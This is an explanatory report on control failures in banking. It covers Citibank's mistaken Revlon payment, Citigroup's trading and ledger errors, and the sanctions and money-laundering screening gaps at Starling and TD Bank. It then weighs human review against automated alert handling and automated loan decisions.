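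The Second Circuit appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022 (*Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP*, 2022). The judges held that the lenders had enough reason for suspicion that they should have asked about the payment, and that the doctrine did not apply because the loan was not yet due (Vinson & Elkins, *Second Circuit Determines Agent's Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders*). Letting the lenders keep the money would have given them a "huge windfall", in the judges' words (quoted in Hill, *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*, 2022). Citibank settled with the last ten lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's case record, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

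Citibank spent 28 months trying to recover money it had sent out in one day. Even at 2% annual interest, going without $500 million for that long costs about $23 million, excluding legal fees.

### A $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a bundle of shares traded together. The trader typed 58 million into the order program's field for the number of units instead of the field for the basket's value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the program prepared to sell $444 billion of shares, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

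The trader checked the order's value before sending it. The program was supposed to calculate this value from the previous day's closing price, but the price feed was down, so the program used −1 instead. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft blocks", which a trader could override, but 65 were "hard blocks", which a trader could not, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms. One soft block covered any basket above $100 million and should have displayed the total, but without market data the program displayed only a message that it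 could not find the value. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once, without scrolling down. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Automatic controls, rather than the trader's checks, then held back most of the order.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order program | 58 | $248 billion |
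| Refused by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the trading system after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Together these controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the order by value. The trading algorithm also spread its sales over the day to match the usual pattern of trading. The firm had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

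A hard limit on the value of a basket would have stopped the whole order before Citigroup sold any shares. Its New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never added one in London. The London program blocked any single share order above $2 billion, but the mistaken basket contained 349 orders averaging $1.27 billion each, so most passed. Knight, too, already used the kind of control it needed, but in another part of the firm. Software there automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

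The New York limit would have let through a $3 billion basket, about 50 times what the trader intended. Human approval could help catch serious mistakes below the limit, if the approver saw the right figure.

### The employee who caught $81 trillion

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The error became public ten months later, when the Financial Times reported it. The Irish Times carried the report as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

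The error began with a false alarm in March, when a filter that looks for sanctions breaches blocked four payments, worth $280 in total, to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not. A second employee checked the transaction and also missed the error, and the bank processed the payment the next morning.

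Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the credit within hours, and no money left it. Citigroup said its controls had promptly identified the error and would also have stopped any money from leaving. The second claim is hard to assess because nobody tried to withdraw the money. A hard limit on the backup screen would have been easy to set, since no customer could legitimately be owed $81 trillion.

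The third employee caught an error that software had not caught soon enough, which is good evidence for keeping people in the process. However, this employee was reviewing after the fact and saw balances that no longer made sense. That made the error much harder to miss than it had been for the two colleagues who were looking at one payment on an unfamiliar screen.

Similarly, eleven minutes after placing the basket in London in 2022, the trader looked at a separate program that showed the desk's overall position. The trader expected the desk to hold $1.075 billion more in shares than it had sold, but the program showed a shortfall of $800 million that was growing quickly. Despite having overridden hundreds of warnings, the trader recognised the mistake from this one total and cancelled the order about three minutes later. Both employees were doing reconciliation, which means comparing two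 records that should agree. It works well because the person does not need to suspect any particular transaction.

### What the failures leave out

These cases make prior approval look worse than it is. When an approver spots an extra zero and sends a payment back, no money moves, so the error doesn't make the news. Even errors that get through often stay secret, because banks do not have to tell regulators about "near misses", in which they process a wrong amount but recover the money. There are no public figures on how many errors approvers catch.

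Citigroup's internal figures give some indication of how many errors human approvers miss. The bank had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to The Irish Times. Former regulators and risk managers called that unusual for an American bank. Experts also described mistakes on the scale of the $81 trillion credit as extremely rare (Lake, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, 2025). In another near miss, an employee pasted an account number into the amount field and created an overpayment of about $6 billion, which the bank found on the next business day (The Washington Times, 2025).

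Even an approver who misses most errors can be worth the cost, as the earlier example of a $10 million transfer showed. With $500 million at stake, the same error rate and the same 13.6% catch rate would save an average of $6,800 per approval. The Revlon case is therefore a better reason to improve the approver's screen than to remove the approver.

### Why three approvers can miss what one misses

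Adding approvers helps most when they miss different errors. Suppose three people each miss 20% of errors, independently. Together they would miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if one error in ten looks correct on the screen they all use, as the Revlon payment did, nobody would notice those errors. If each approver still missed 20% of the others, one approver would miss 28% of all errors, three would miss 10.7%, and even a hundred would miss 10%.

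Citibank could have gained more by showing its third approver the total that would leave the bank beside the total that was due. Seeing $900 million next to $7.8 million, he could have spotted the error without knowing what the three fields meant.

People may also take less care when they know that colleagues will check too. If each of three approvers caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, together they would miss about 22%, slightly more than the 20% that one careful person would miss alone. The Revlon payment does not prove this, since the mistaken belief about the fields is enough to explain all three approvals.

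Shared responsibility caused more visible damage in London in 2022. The team that normally watched the traders' automated orders was short of staff and, because of planned leave, had handed its work to another desk eight minutes before the trader placed the basket. That desk, which usually watched clients' orders, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none on. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they rang other trading desks and read newswires to find out why it was falling. They learned that their own firm was involved only after the trader had cancelled the order, when a senior manager told them.

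A second Citigroup team was supposed to provide independent monitoring, but it did not help stop the error either. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the team's system had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the desk on duty 20 minutes after the cancellation, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

### When warnings are too many to read

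The 711 warnings would have filled 40 screens of 18 lines, and reading them at three seconds a line would have taken the trader about 36 minutes. Most of the warnings concerned single shares in the basket, but the trader needed to know only that the whole basket was more than 7,000 times too large. The FCA criticised the firm for combining every kind of warning in one pop-up and for letting traders override the warnings without reading them. A program that asked the trader to retype the intended total and compared it with its own calculation would have given a much clearer warning.

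Warnings also become less effective when people see them too often. In November 2020, a trader on the same kind of desk closed a pop-up that correctly reported a problem with price limits. The trader later explained that faults in the market data often triggered such pop-ups. The loss was small, but the incident suggests that traders had learned to treat the pop-ups as a nuisance. Audits that year found that managers in a related share-trading business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks, so the bank had little idea whether the warnings changed anyone's behaviour.

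How alerts are ranked and grouped also matters. In 2018 an exchange rejected two matching Citigroup orders, one to buy 3.5 million shares of a company and one to sell the same number, because both were too large. The monitoring screen did not rank alerts by size or show that the two orders belonged together. Staff split the buy order and resent part of it, but did not see the alert for the sell order until the market had closed. Resending only the buy order made matters worse, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

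### How hard limits fail

Hard limits stopped more of the 2022 order than any person did, but people set those limits and can weaken them. In March 2020, when share prices were volatile at the start of the pandemic, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. It did not review the threshold again until after the 2022 error, and restored it to 5% four days after the error. The 15% threshold had suspended only 8 of the mistaken orders. A 5% threshold would have suspended more, although neither regulator estimated how much of the loss it would have prevented.

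A limit also works poorly if the people it restrains can change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders in equity derivatives (contracts whose value depends on share prices) made about 985 unapproved changes to the maximum size in their automatic quoting system. They did not know that the bank's rules required approval. Most of the changes were probably harmless, since only 31 raised the limit.

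A software change can switch off a limit without anyone noticing. Early in 2021 Citigroup disabled a check in one system because another system already performed it, but a bug caused the change to disable a control against duplicate orders as well. In May the system began sending about 600 orders a second for a single company's shares, and it had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. Knight had a very similar failure nine years earlier. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's own monitors did not, because their alerts came from the control that the bug had disabled. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time rather than following an order through all of them.

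### How far each error could be undone

The size of an error was a poor guide to its cost. The $81 trillion credit was by far the largest but cost Citigroup nothing directly, because it moved between two of the bank's own ledger accounts and the bank could reverse it. The Revlon payment had reached other firms, which had a plausible legal claim to the money. Knight and Citigroup's London traders had dealt with strangers on public exchanges, so they mostly had to close their unwanted positions at whatever price the market offered.

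Checking an action beforehand is therefore most useful for transfers to outsiders and for trades. For internal entries, a bank can often rely on reconciliation if it happens before anyone can withdraw the money. A bank could also protect some transfers this way by delaying large outgoing payments until staff have compared the day's totals, but recipients would get their money later.

Contracts can also make a payment easier to reverse. After Furman's ruling in 2021, banks and lenders began adding loan agreement clauses that require lenders to return money an agent has sent by mistake. Lawyers call them "Revlon blockers", according to Vinson & Elkins. Such a clause would have given Citibank a much stronger claim to the $900 million, though it would not have stopped the bank from sending it.

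## Financial crime checks that failed unnoticed at Starling Bank and TD Bank

Staff at Knight and Citigroup found their largest errors within minutes or days, because shares or money had clearly gone to the wrong place. Financial crime checks can fail for years without any such sign, because money launderers do not complain when a bank fails to stop them. For more than five years Starling, a British app-based bank, checked its customers against only about 1% of the people on Britain's sanctions list. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, did not automatically check 92% of its transactions for money laundering between 2018 and 2024.

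### How the software raises alerts

Sanctions screening checks customers, and the people they pay, against official lists of people banks must not serve. The software raises an alert when a person's details match an entry closely enough, and an employee decides whether it is the same person. The software has to allow for different spellings, such as Yusuf and Youssef, so it also flags innocent people with similar names. Governments keep adding names to the lists, so banks must also rescreen existing customers.

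Transaction monitoring looks for patterns that suggest money laundering, such as large cash deposits that leave the account again within hours. Banks write these patterns into rules called scenarios. When transactions match a scenario, the software raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to drop it, investigate further or report the customer, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024). American banks normally have 30 days after first detecting the suspicious facts to send a report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). The money has often moved by then, so monitoring is mostly review after the fact.

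Most alerts are false because honest customers far outnumber criminals, as in card fraud. Sudan writes in *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* that more than 95% of transaction alerts are false. Sudan works for a technology vendor and credits the figure to a legal journal, and Retail Banker International calls it an estimate that "keeps popping up", so it is not an official rate. The figure also depends on analysts' judgement, because an alert usually counts as false when an analyst sees no reason to pursue it. If the analyst is wrong, the bank may never find out.

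### Starling's 39 names

Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In July 2017, a wrong setting in its screening software meant that it checked customers against only those people on the sanctions list who were British citizens or lived in Britain. They made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, according to the FCA, which fined the bank £29 million in September 2024. A sanctioned person with no known link to Britain could open an account without raising an alert.

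Starling's compliance staff discovered the fault in January 2023, when they reviewed the whole screening process. The software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers since at least the start of July 2022. Nobody had noticed, because the bank kept no regular figures on alerts. It also had no record of ever testing the software, and its written procedure for staff did not explain what a screening alert was.

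Starling corrected the setting in February 2023 and rescreened 3.5 million customers in two weeks. This produced about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. The bank found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account. It had also been screening payments with a tool built for customers' names, and had not screened some payments to and from other countries. A review of almost 4 million past payments raised 795,712 alerts, one for every five payments, and took until September 2024. Starling reported several possible sanctions breaches to the authorities as a result.

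A technical mistake created the gap, but Starling's managers had a clear warning almost two years before their staff closed it. In March 2021 the FCA wrote to tell the bank that it was checking customers only against sanctioned people with known links to Britain, although its own policy promised to use British, European, United Nations and American lists. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who moved to Britain without the authorities' knowledge, and gave little reason for doing so.

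The same fine covered a second failure. In September 2021 Starling agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. Consultants later found that nobody had told the engineers responsible for changing the software about the agreement. In one case, a control stopped updating and let in 294 customers whom the bank had already expelled over financial crime. Engineers fixed the control within a day of discovering the problem, so the harm came mainly from the time it went unnoticed. Breaches fell sharply after Starling introduced automatic daily checks in 2023, but the bank did not report a month without any until April 2024.

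### Why few alerts can look like success

A screening program may raise no alerts because the bank has no sanctioned customers, or because the program is checking hardly anyone. A manager who sees only the number of alerts cannot tell which is true. The broken program even looks more efficient than a working one, because analysts have to spend time on every alert.

Measuring the share of alerts that lead to a report can be misleading too. Suppose a scenario raises 1,000 alerts a month, and 50 of them lead to a report. The bank then doubles the amount of cash that triggers an alert. The scenario now raises 200 alerts a month, and 30 lead to a report. The success rate has risen from 5% to 15% and the workload has fallen by four-fifths, but 20 suspicious customers a month now go unreported. FinCEN found that TD's early reviews of its scenarios focused on this success rate and on reducing false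 alerts.

Banks can look for such losses with threshold testing, in which analysts examine transactions just below the level that triggers an alert. If many of them are suspicious, the level is too high. In early 2018 another American bank settled with prosecutors partly because it had stopped such testing, and a senior TD executive assured colleagues that TD did it for every scenario. But from 2018 to 2022 TD tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios, according to the US Department of Justice.

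### What TD Bank did not monitor

Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, TD's software did not monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which was 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. The unmonitored transactions therefore averaged about $1,250, compared with about $5,000 for the monitored ones. The US Department of Justice acknowledges that many of the unmonitored transactions were lower risk. But they also included most cheques, transfers between accounts at TD, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries most American wages and bill payments.

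Some of the gaps came from faults in the software or its data. In June 2023, about 7% of TD's outgoing international transfers had "US" in the destination country field, so scenarios for high-risk countries could miss them. Staff thought this might have been happening for ten years. An upgrade of the monitoring software, due in October 2017, took until December 2019. TD froze its scenarios in the meantime, and again while it prepared to replace the software.

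However, managers left the biggest gaps on purpose, even when employees objected. In 2012 staff proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments, but an executive refused. Another employee raised the lack of ACH and cheque monitoring in 2019 and 2020, also without success. In 2011 TD switched off a monitoring scenario for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust and restore it, but left it off until late 2022.

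TD made many of these choices to limit spending. Senior executives expected each department's budget to stay flat each year. The bank spent less on anti-money-laundering checks in the United States in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26%. For one set of scenarios on high-risk countries, executives approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Updating the full list of countries for cash machine withdrawals would have increased alerts by more than 250%, according to FinCEN.

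A scenario could also be in place but unable to catch anything. TD customers sent and received more than $75 billion through Zelle, an American service for payments between individuals. In 2020 the bank added Zelle to two scenarios designed for much larger transfers. These raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD capped a customer's Zelle payments at $10,000 in 30 days. The US Department of Justice concluded that Zelle activity effectively could not meet the conditions for an alert. TD nevertheless told a regulator that it was monitoring Zelle.

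Three criminal networks moved about $670 million through TD Bank. TD pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties to settle the criminal case, according to the US Department of Justice. FinCEN imposed another $1.3 billion in penalties, according to MLex's *TD Bank fined record $1.3 billion by US FinCEN for anti-money laundering* (2024). TD neither admitted nor denied the FinCEN findings that go beyond its guilty plea.

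### What the branch staff saw

Employees in TD's branches noticed the largest of the three networks long before the bank stopped it. In 2021, one branch employee asked a colleague, "How is that not money laundering", and the colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". The network's leader, Da Ying Sze, carried cash into branches and paid it into other people's accounts, sometimes while the account holder sat in the background. On one day in July 2020, he handled $372,000 in cash at one New York branch and $290,000 at another.

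Monitoring software can check an account number and an amount, but not who is standing at the counter. TD relied on branch staff to report what they saw there, and some did. The team that received their reports was understaffed, so in August 2020 a manager let it tell branches that they did not need to keep reporting the same customers. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk.

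One TD executive also received regular reports that listed companies in Sze's network among the biggest buyers of bank cheques. She did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives received them too. She was the only recipient, so this control, like the three-person approval of the Revlon payment, was weaker than it looked.

TD's employees were a weak point as well as a safeguard. Sze gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Five other TD employees opened accounts that criminals used to move about $39 million to Colombia, and most of the five took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account. TD did not identify them until police arrested the first one in October 2023. A bank that depends on reports from its branches therefore also needs checks that the branches do not control.

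### Three tests that would have exposed the faults

Both banks could have found out without advanced technology that their checks were not working. Staff can test a control by planting cases that should trigger it, counting what it covers, or comparing the number of alerts with the number they expect.

| Test | What staff compare | Likely result at Starling | Likely result at TD |
|---|---|---|---|
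| Planted cases | Invented cases that should raise an alert, and the alerts that follow | No alert for almost any name picked at random from the list | No alert for a business's large cash deposits |
| Coverage count | Everything the software should check, and everything it does check | 39 of 3,088 people | 8 of every 100 transactions |
| Expected and actual alerts | A forecast based on similar customers, and the real number | Thousands expected in seven months, none raised | About 161 expected on one account, none raised |

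Starling could have planted a fictional customer in a test copy of its system, using the name and details of someone on the sanctions list. A person picked at random from the list had a 98.7% chance of being one the software ignored, so a few minutes' work would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The choice has to be random because a tester who picked a well-known London resident might have received an alert and concluded that the software worked. Testers should also vary the spelling and include recent additions to the list, since each planted case tests only one way the software can fail.

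A coverage count compares the number of transactions in a bank's accounts with the number that reach its monitoring software. It is a kind of reconciliation, like the comparison of totals that caught Citigroup's largest errors. TD never did this count for its old software, according to FinCEN, and for several years TD wrongly stated in its internal assessments that the software covered ACH payments, when it covered only the small international part.

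Starling could have forecast alerts from its own growth. It gained an average of about 590,000 customers a year between 2017 and 2023. After the repair, it found one alert for every 73 customers. At that rate, seven months' worth of new customers should have produced roughly 4,700 alerts. Even if the true number were half or double that, zero alerts would have been alarming.

In the clearest case at TD, a group of companies that claimed to trade in gold, diamonds and jewellery deposited more than $122 million in cash into one account without triggering any automatic alerts. The cash scenario that TD had switched off in 2011 would have raised about 161 alerts on that account in 13 months, and another 271 on business accounts linked to Sze, according to the US Department of Justice.

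Tests help only if somebody acts on the results. In August 2023, TD employees compared the old monitoring software with its planned replacement, and one senior manager wrote, "WOW, there is a significant difference". A later presentation put the difference at $220 billion of transactions a month, and executives saw at least four such presentations in about six months. According to FinCEN, the bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the extra alerts, but it did nothing to reduce the risk until a regulator learned of the gap. Test results should therefore also go to someone who does not have to pay for the extra analysts, such as the board's audit committee or the regulator.

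### Letting AI agents handle the alerts

If better coverage triples the number of alerts, banks have a reason to want software that handles them. An AI agent could collect a customer's records, compare their passport with the entry on a sanctions list, search for news about them and draft a reason to close the alert or pass it on. It could then wait for an analyst's approval or close the alert itself.

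Financial firms already use AI to check customers' identities and to check for money laundering, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. The FSB adds that firms have reported faster and more accurate identity checks. These are the firms' own reports, and a faster check is not evidence that the software clears the right people. Vendors also publish claims, but they benefit from describing older methods as a failure, as Sudan's article does.

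It is less clear whether a person still signs off each closed alert. British financial firms still mostly keep people in the loop, but Mills thinks many could have built AI into almost every function, including compliance, by 2030. Those are industry-wide descriptions, and individual banks may treat alerts more or less cautiously than their other work.

Software that sorts alerts is safer than software that closes them, but only if analysts reach the end of the queue. TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018 and left thousands uninvestigated for almost a year. With such a backlog, ranking an alert last has nearly the same effect as closing it.

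### Tired analysts or silent mistakes

TD's experience strongly supports the view that overloaded staff are a poor safeguard. Its backlogs contributed to more than 6,000 late reports, covering over $500 million of suspicious activity. The bank hired contractors to help, but employees described the contractors' work as "shoddy". Analysts investigating the supposed jewellery traders closed alerts when the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed that firms in the same trade had good reason to pay each other. If 19 alerts in 20 are false, an analyst who closes every alert is right 95% of the time. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more prompts.

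The opposing worry is that software would make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale without anyone finding out. For example, software trained on the bank's past decisions could learn the analysts' mistake about "jewels" and apply it to every alert.

Even a low error rate can hide many suspicious customers. Suppose a bank has 70,000 alerts and should report 5% of them, or 3,500. Software closes 56,000 of the alerts and is right 99% of the time. The other 1% is 560 suspicious cases, or 16% of those the bank should have reported, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise the software as 99% accurate.

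Requiring an analyst to approve all 56,000 closures would take 28,000 hours at half an hour each and bring back the backlog. A random sample of 500 would take 250 hours and contain about five mistakes on average. Even if analysts recognised only half of the mistakes they saw, they would have about a 92% chance of spotting at least one. The bank would then know that the software was missing suspicious cases, and staff could review the types of alert where the errors occurred. Sampling alone would not recover the suspicious cases outside the sample.

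Automatic closure is therefore defensible where a bank samples the closed alerts and can reopen them, but hard to defend where the bank reports only how many alerts it has cleared. Sanctions matches need more caution than ordinary monitoring alerts, because a single wrong closure can break the law and let the money leave. Software could close obvious sanctions mismatches, such as a customer 40 years younger than the person on the list, and leave close matches to an analyst.

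A bank could compare analysts with software by planting the same suspicious cases among the alerts each handles. This would show how many cases each misses, and whether an analyst who checks the software's decisions catches any that it missed. The planted cases would have to include kinds of laundering that the bank has previously overlooked, because otherwise both could score well by catching only crimes it already knows how to find. Such a test would not have helped with most of TD's transactions, which never raised an alert.

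## Automated loan decisions and the right to human review

An honest borrower who is refused a loan may well complain, unlike a money launderer whose alert a bank closes by mistake. Lenders now leave many loan decisions to software, and European and British law let applicants ask for a person to review an automated refusal. Whether the review improves the decision depends mostly on whether the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

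### From a credit score to a decision

A lender starts with what applicants report, such as income and rent. It usually adds a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people have repaid earlier debts. The lender's model uses both to estimate the probability of default, or failure to repay. A credit score expresses the same kind of estimate on another scale, usually with higher numbers for safer borrowers.

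The lender then chooses a cut-off. Suppose it makes one-year loans of $10,000, earns $800 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. If the risk of default is *p*, the expected profit is 800(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p*, which falls to zero when *p* is about 11.8%. The lender could approve everyone below that figure and refuse everyone above it. Or it could have the software approve applicants below 9%, refuse those above 15% and refer the rest to a loan officer.

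| Estimated risk of default | Expected profit per loan | Number who would repay, out of 100 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $460 | 95 | Software approves |
| 10% | $120 | 90 | Loan officer |
| 12% | −$16 | 88 | Loan officer |
| 20% | −$560 | 80 | Software refuses |

Even a very good model leads the lender to refuse many people who would have repaid. Four in five applicants with a 20% risk of default would repay, but the lender can't tell which four, and it would lose more on the one who defaults than it would earn from the others.

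Referring a borderline application to an officer is worth the money only if the officer can learn something new. At a 12% risk of default, approving the loan instead of refusing it costs the lender $16 on average, so an officer who only rereads the score can save almost nothing. But suppose one in five of these applicants has a document, such as a contract for a better job, that lowers their estimated risk to 5%. Each time the officer finds one, the lender can approve a loan with an expected profit of $460 that it would otherwise have refused. Averaged over all the applications reviewed, the gain is $92 each, which more than covers a review cost of $40.

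According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, an algorithm can overlook details such as a sudden change in income because a parent is receiving parental benefits, or property the applicant could offer as security.

Scoring can be very profitable even without such refinements. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, estimated that automated credit scoring raised profits at a large car finance company by roughly $1,000 per loan. Screening out risky borrowers and offering more generous loans to safe ones contributed about equally to the increase.

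Like banks that refuse card payments, lenders get little feedback on their mistaken refusals, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. In the example, 200 loans to people with an estimated default risk of 15% would lose $44,000 on average if the model were right. If only 8% of them defaulted, the lender would learn that it had been turning away profitable customers.

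### Underwriters against software in car loans

The most direct comparison of people and software comes from one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. In 2013 it introduced an automated system alongside its human underwriters, the employees who decide on applications and set the terms. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships. The lender had randomly assigned each application to an underwriter or the system, with equal probability.

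The applications led to about 140,000 loans. The human underwriters' loans made a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's made 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. The machine's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%.

Some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. Interest rates on the software's loans were about 0.44 percentage points higher, which adds roughly $88 in the first year on a $20,000 loan. The comparison covers only loans that the lender made, so it cannot show whether people or software rejected more applicants who would have repaid.

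The human underwriters did especially badly where their own interests conflicted with the lender's. They had to outbid other lenders for each loan, and the lender restricted high-risk borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value. This limit restrained the size of loans, but an underwriter who wanted to win could still offer a risky borrower a low rate just below it. Among loans just below the limit, the machine's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters', and its profit advantage grew from 10.2% to 27.9%.

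According to the later journal version of *Rise of the Machines*, the underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. Many lenders let software handle the easy applications and give the hard ones to people, but at this lender that would have given the underwriters the loans on which they performed worst.

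### Suppliers who could adjust the model

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested a different use of human judgement. They studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later, which is a form of lending. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose model scores customers from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to pay on time and recommends a credit limit for each.

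From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers could move a slider on the screen to raise or lower the recommended limit. They were told to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation. Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment tested the effect of giving people more discretion and did not compare people with software.

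Over the next two months, the suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the others, without lending more overall. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases in credit, shifting it towards customers the model rated as riskier. They mostly used the slider to find good customers whom the model had underrated.

The gains came mainly from private companies with no public accounts and no presence on social media. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies, or for private ones with a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. The model already had a lot of information about these companies, so the suppliers had little to add.

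When several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion made late payment worse. Total orders grew 68% more at suppliers with the slider, so they may have knowingly accepted some bad debts to win sales, whereas the model was designed only to predict payment.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the car loans. It covers only two months, and a company paying a month late is not equivalent to a car buyer defaulting. The researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, which makes chance findings more likely. One of them also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

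### Why both results can hold

Unlike the car lender, which replaced people with software, Credit2B let people correct the software. Even if a lender's model beats its underwriters, the lender could still gain by letting a well-informed employee change a few of the model's decisions.

The suppliers were also better informed than the car lender's underwriters. They took orders from the same customers month after month and could hear about a big new contract before it reached any database. The underwriters judged applications from thousands of dealerships and probably knew little beyond what was in the file. An application can be hard to judge because the outcome is unpredictable, or because the model lacks facts that somebody else has. A loan officer can help only if they have those facts or can get them.

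In the two experiments, underwriters competing for car loans and suppliers competing for the same customer both took on worse risks. A lender that wants useful human judgement should therefore avoid paying its reviewers by the number of loans they approve.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in China that lends to small businesses. They found that its loan officers added more to the profit from the AI's recommendations when they used soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to record as data, such as a shop owner's reputation among neighbours. The officers added less when their interests diverged from the company's. The company had let AI decide alone from 2021 but brought its loan officers back in mid-2023.

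Officers also need to know when to overrule the model. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied this in a field experiment with loan evaluators. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and that evaluators improved on it by correcting a small number of its mistakes. Evaluators did best when they overruled it because its reasons seemed inconsistent. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusal while listing mostly favourable facts about the applicant. Evaluators who overruled it too often made worse decisions.

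Only some evaluators could see the algorithm's main reasons. Seeing them did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it helped them choose when to disagree. They refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. The fraud analysts described earlier gained nothing from explanations, so a lender should test explanations on its own staff before relying on them.

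### Bias in the model and in the reviewer

A model can learn discrimination from past lending decisions, and a human reviewer may not correct it, because loan officers discriminate too. Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, showed 720 loan officers in Egypt past loan applications with the applicants' names varied at random. The officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it carried a man's name. The gap was concentrated in poor-quality loans, so the officers were mainly too generous to men rather than too harsh on women.

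Discrimination can also appear in the terms of a loan, where a lender that checks only approval rates would not notice it. Brock and De Haas (2021) ran a similar experiment with 334 Turkish loan officers. The officers approved men and women equally often, but they were 26% more likely to demand a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not) when the application appeared to come from a woman.

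*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment mentioned earlier with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals, which looked at what happens when biased people work with AI. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. The bankers earned money according to how much a chosen borrower had repaid in an earlier game. One group decided alone, a second received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

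Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference. Those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI, but they departed from the advice so often that they earned no more than the group without AI. They still followed it often enough to pick up its bias.

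Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a better result from a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had both a lot of information about each applicant and an explanation from the machine predicted repayment more accurately and showed less gender bias. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants saw only six characteristics per applicant and the AI's grades, which left them little to investigate. This may explain some of the difference, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

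Some lenders might send reviewers only the applications for which the model's prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes two ways this could harm applicants. In the first, the prediction is uncertain because the model's data included few people from the applicant's group, and the reviewer accepts the unfavourable estimate anyway. In the second, the estimate favours approval, but the reviewer refuses the loan because of prejudice or a dislike of uncertain predictions. The paper describes the second as more troubling.

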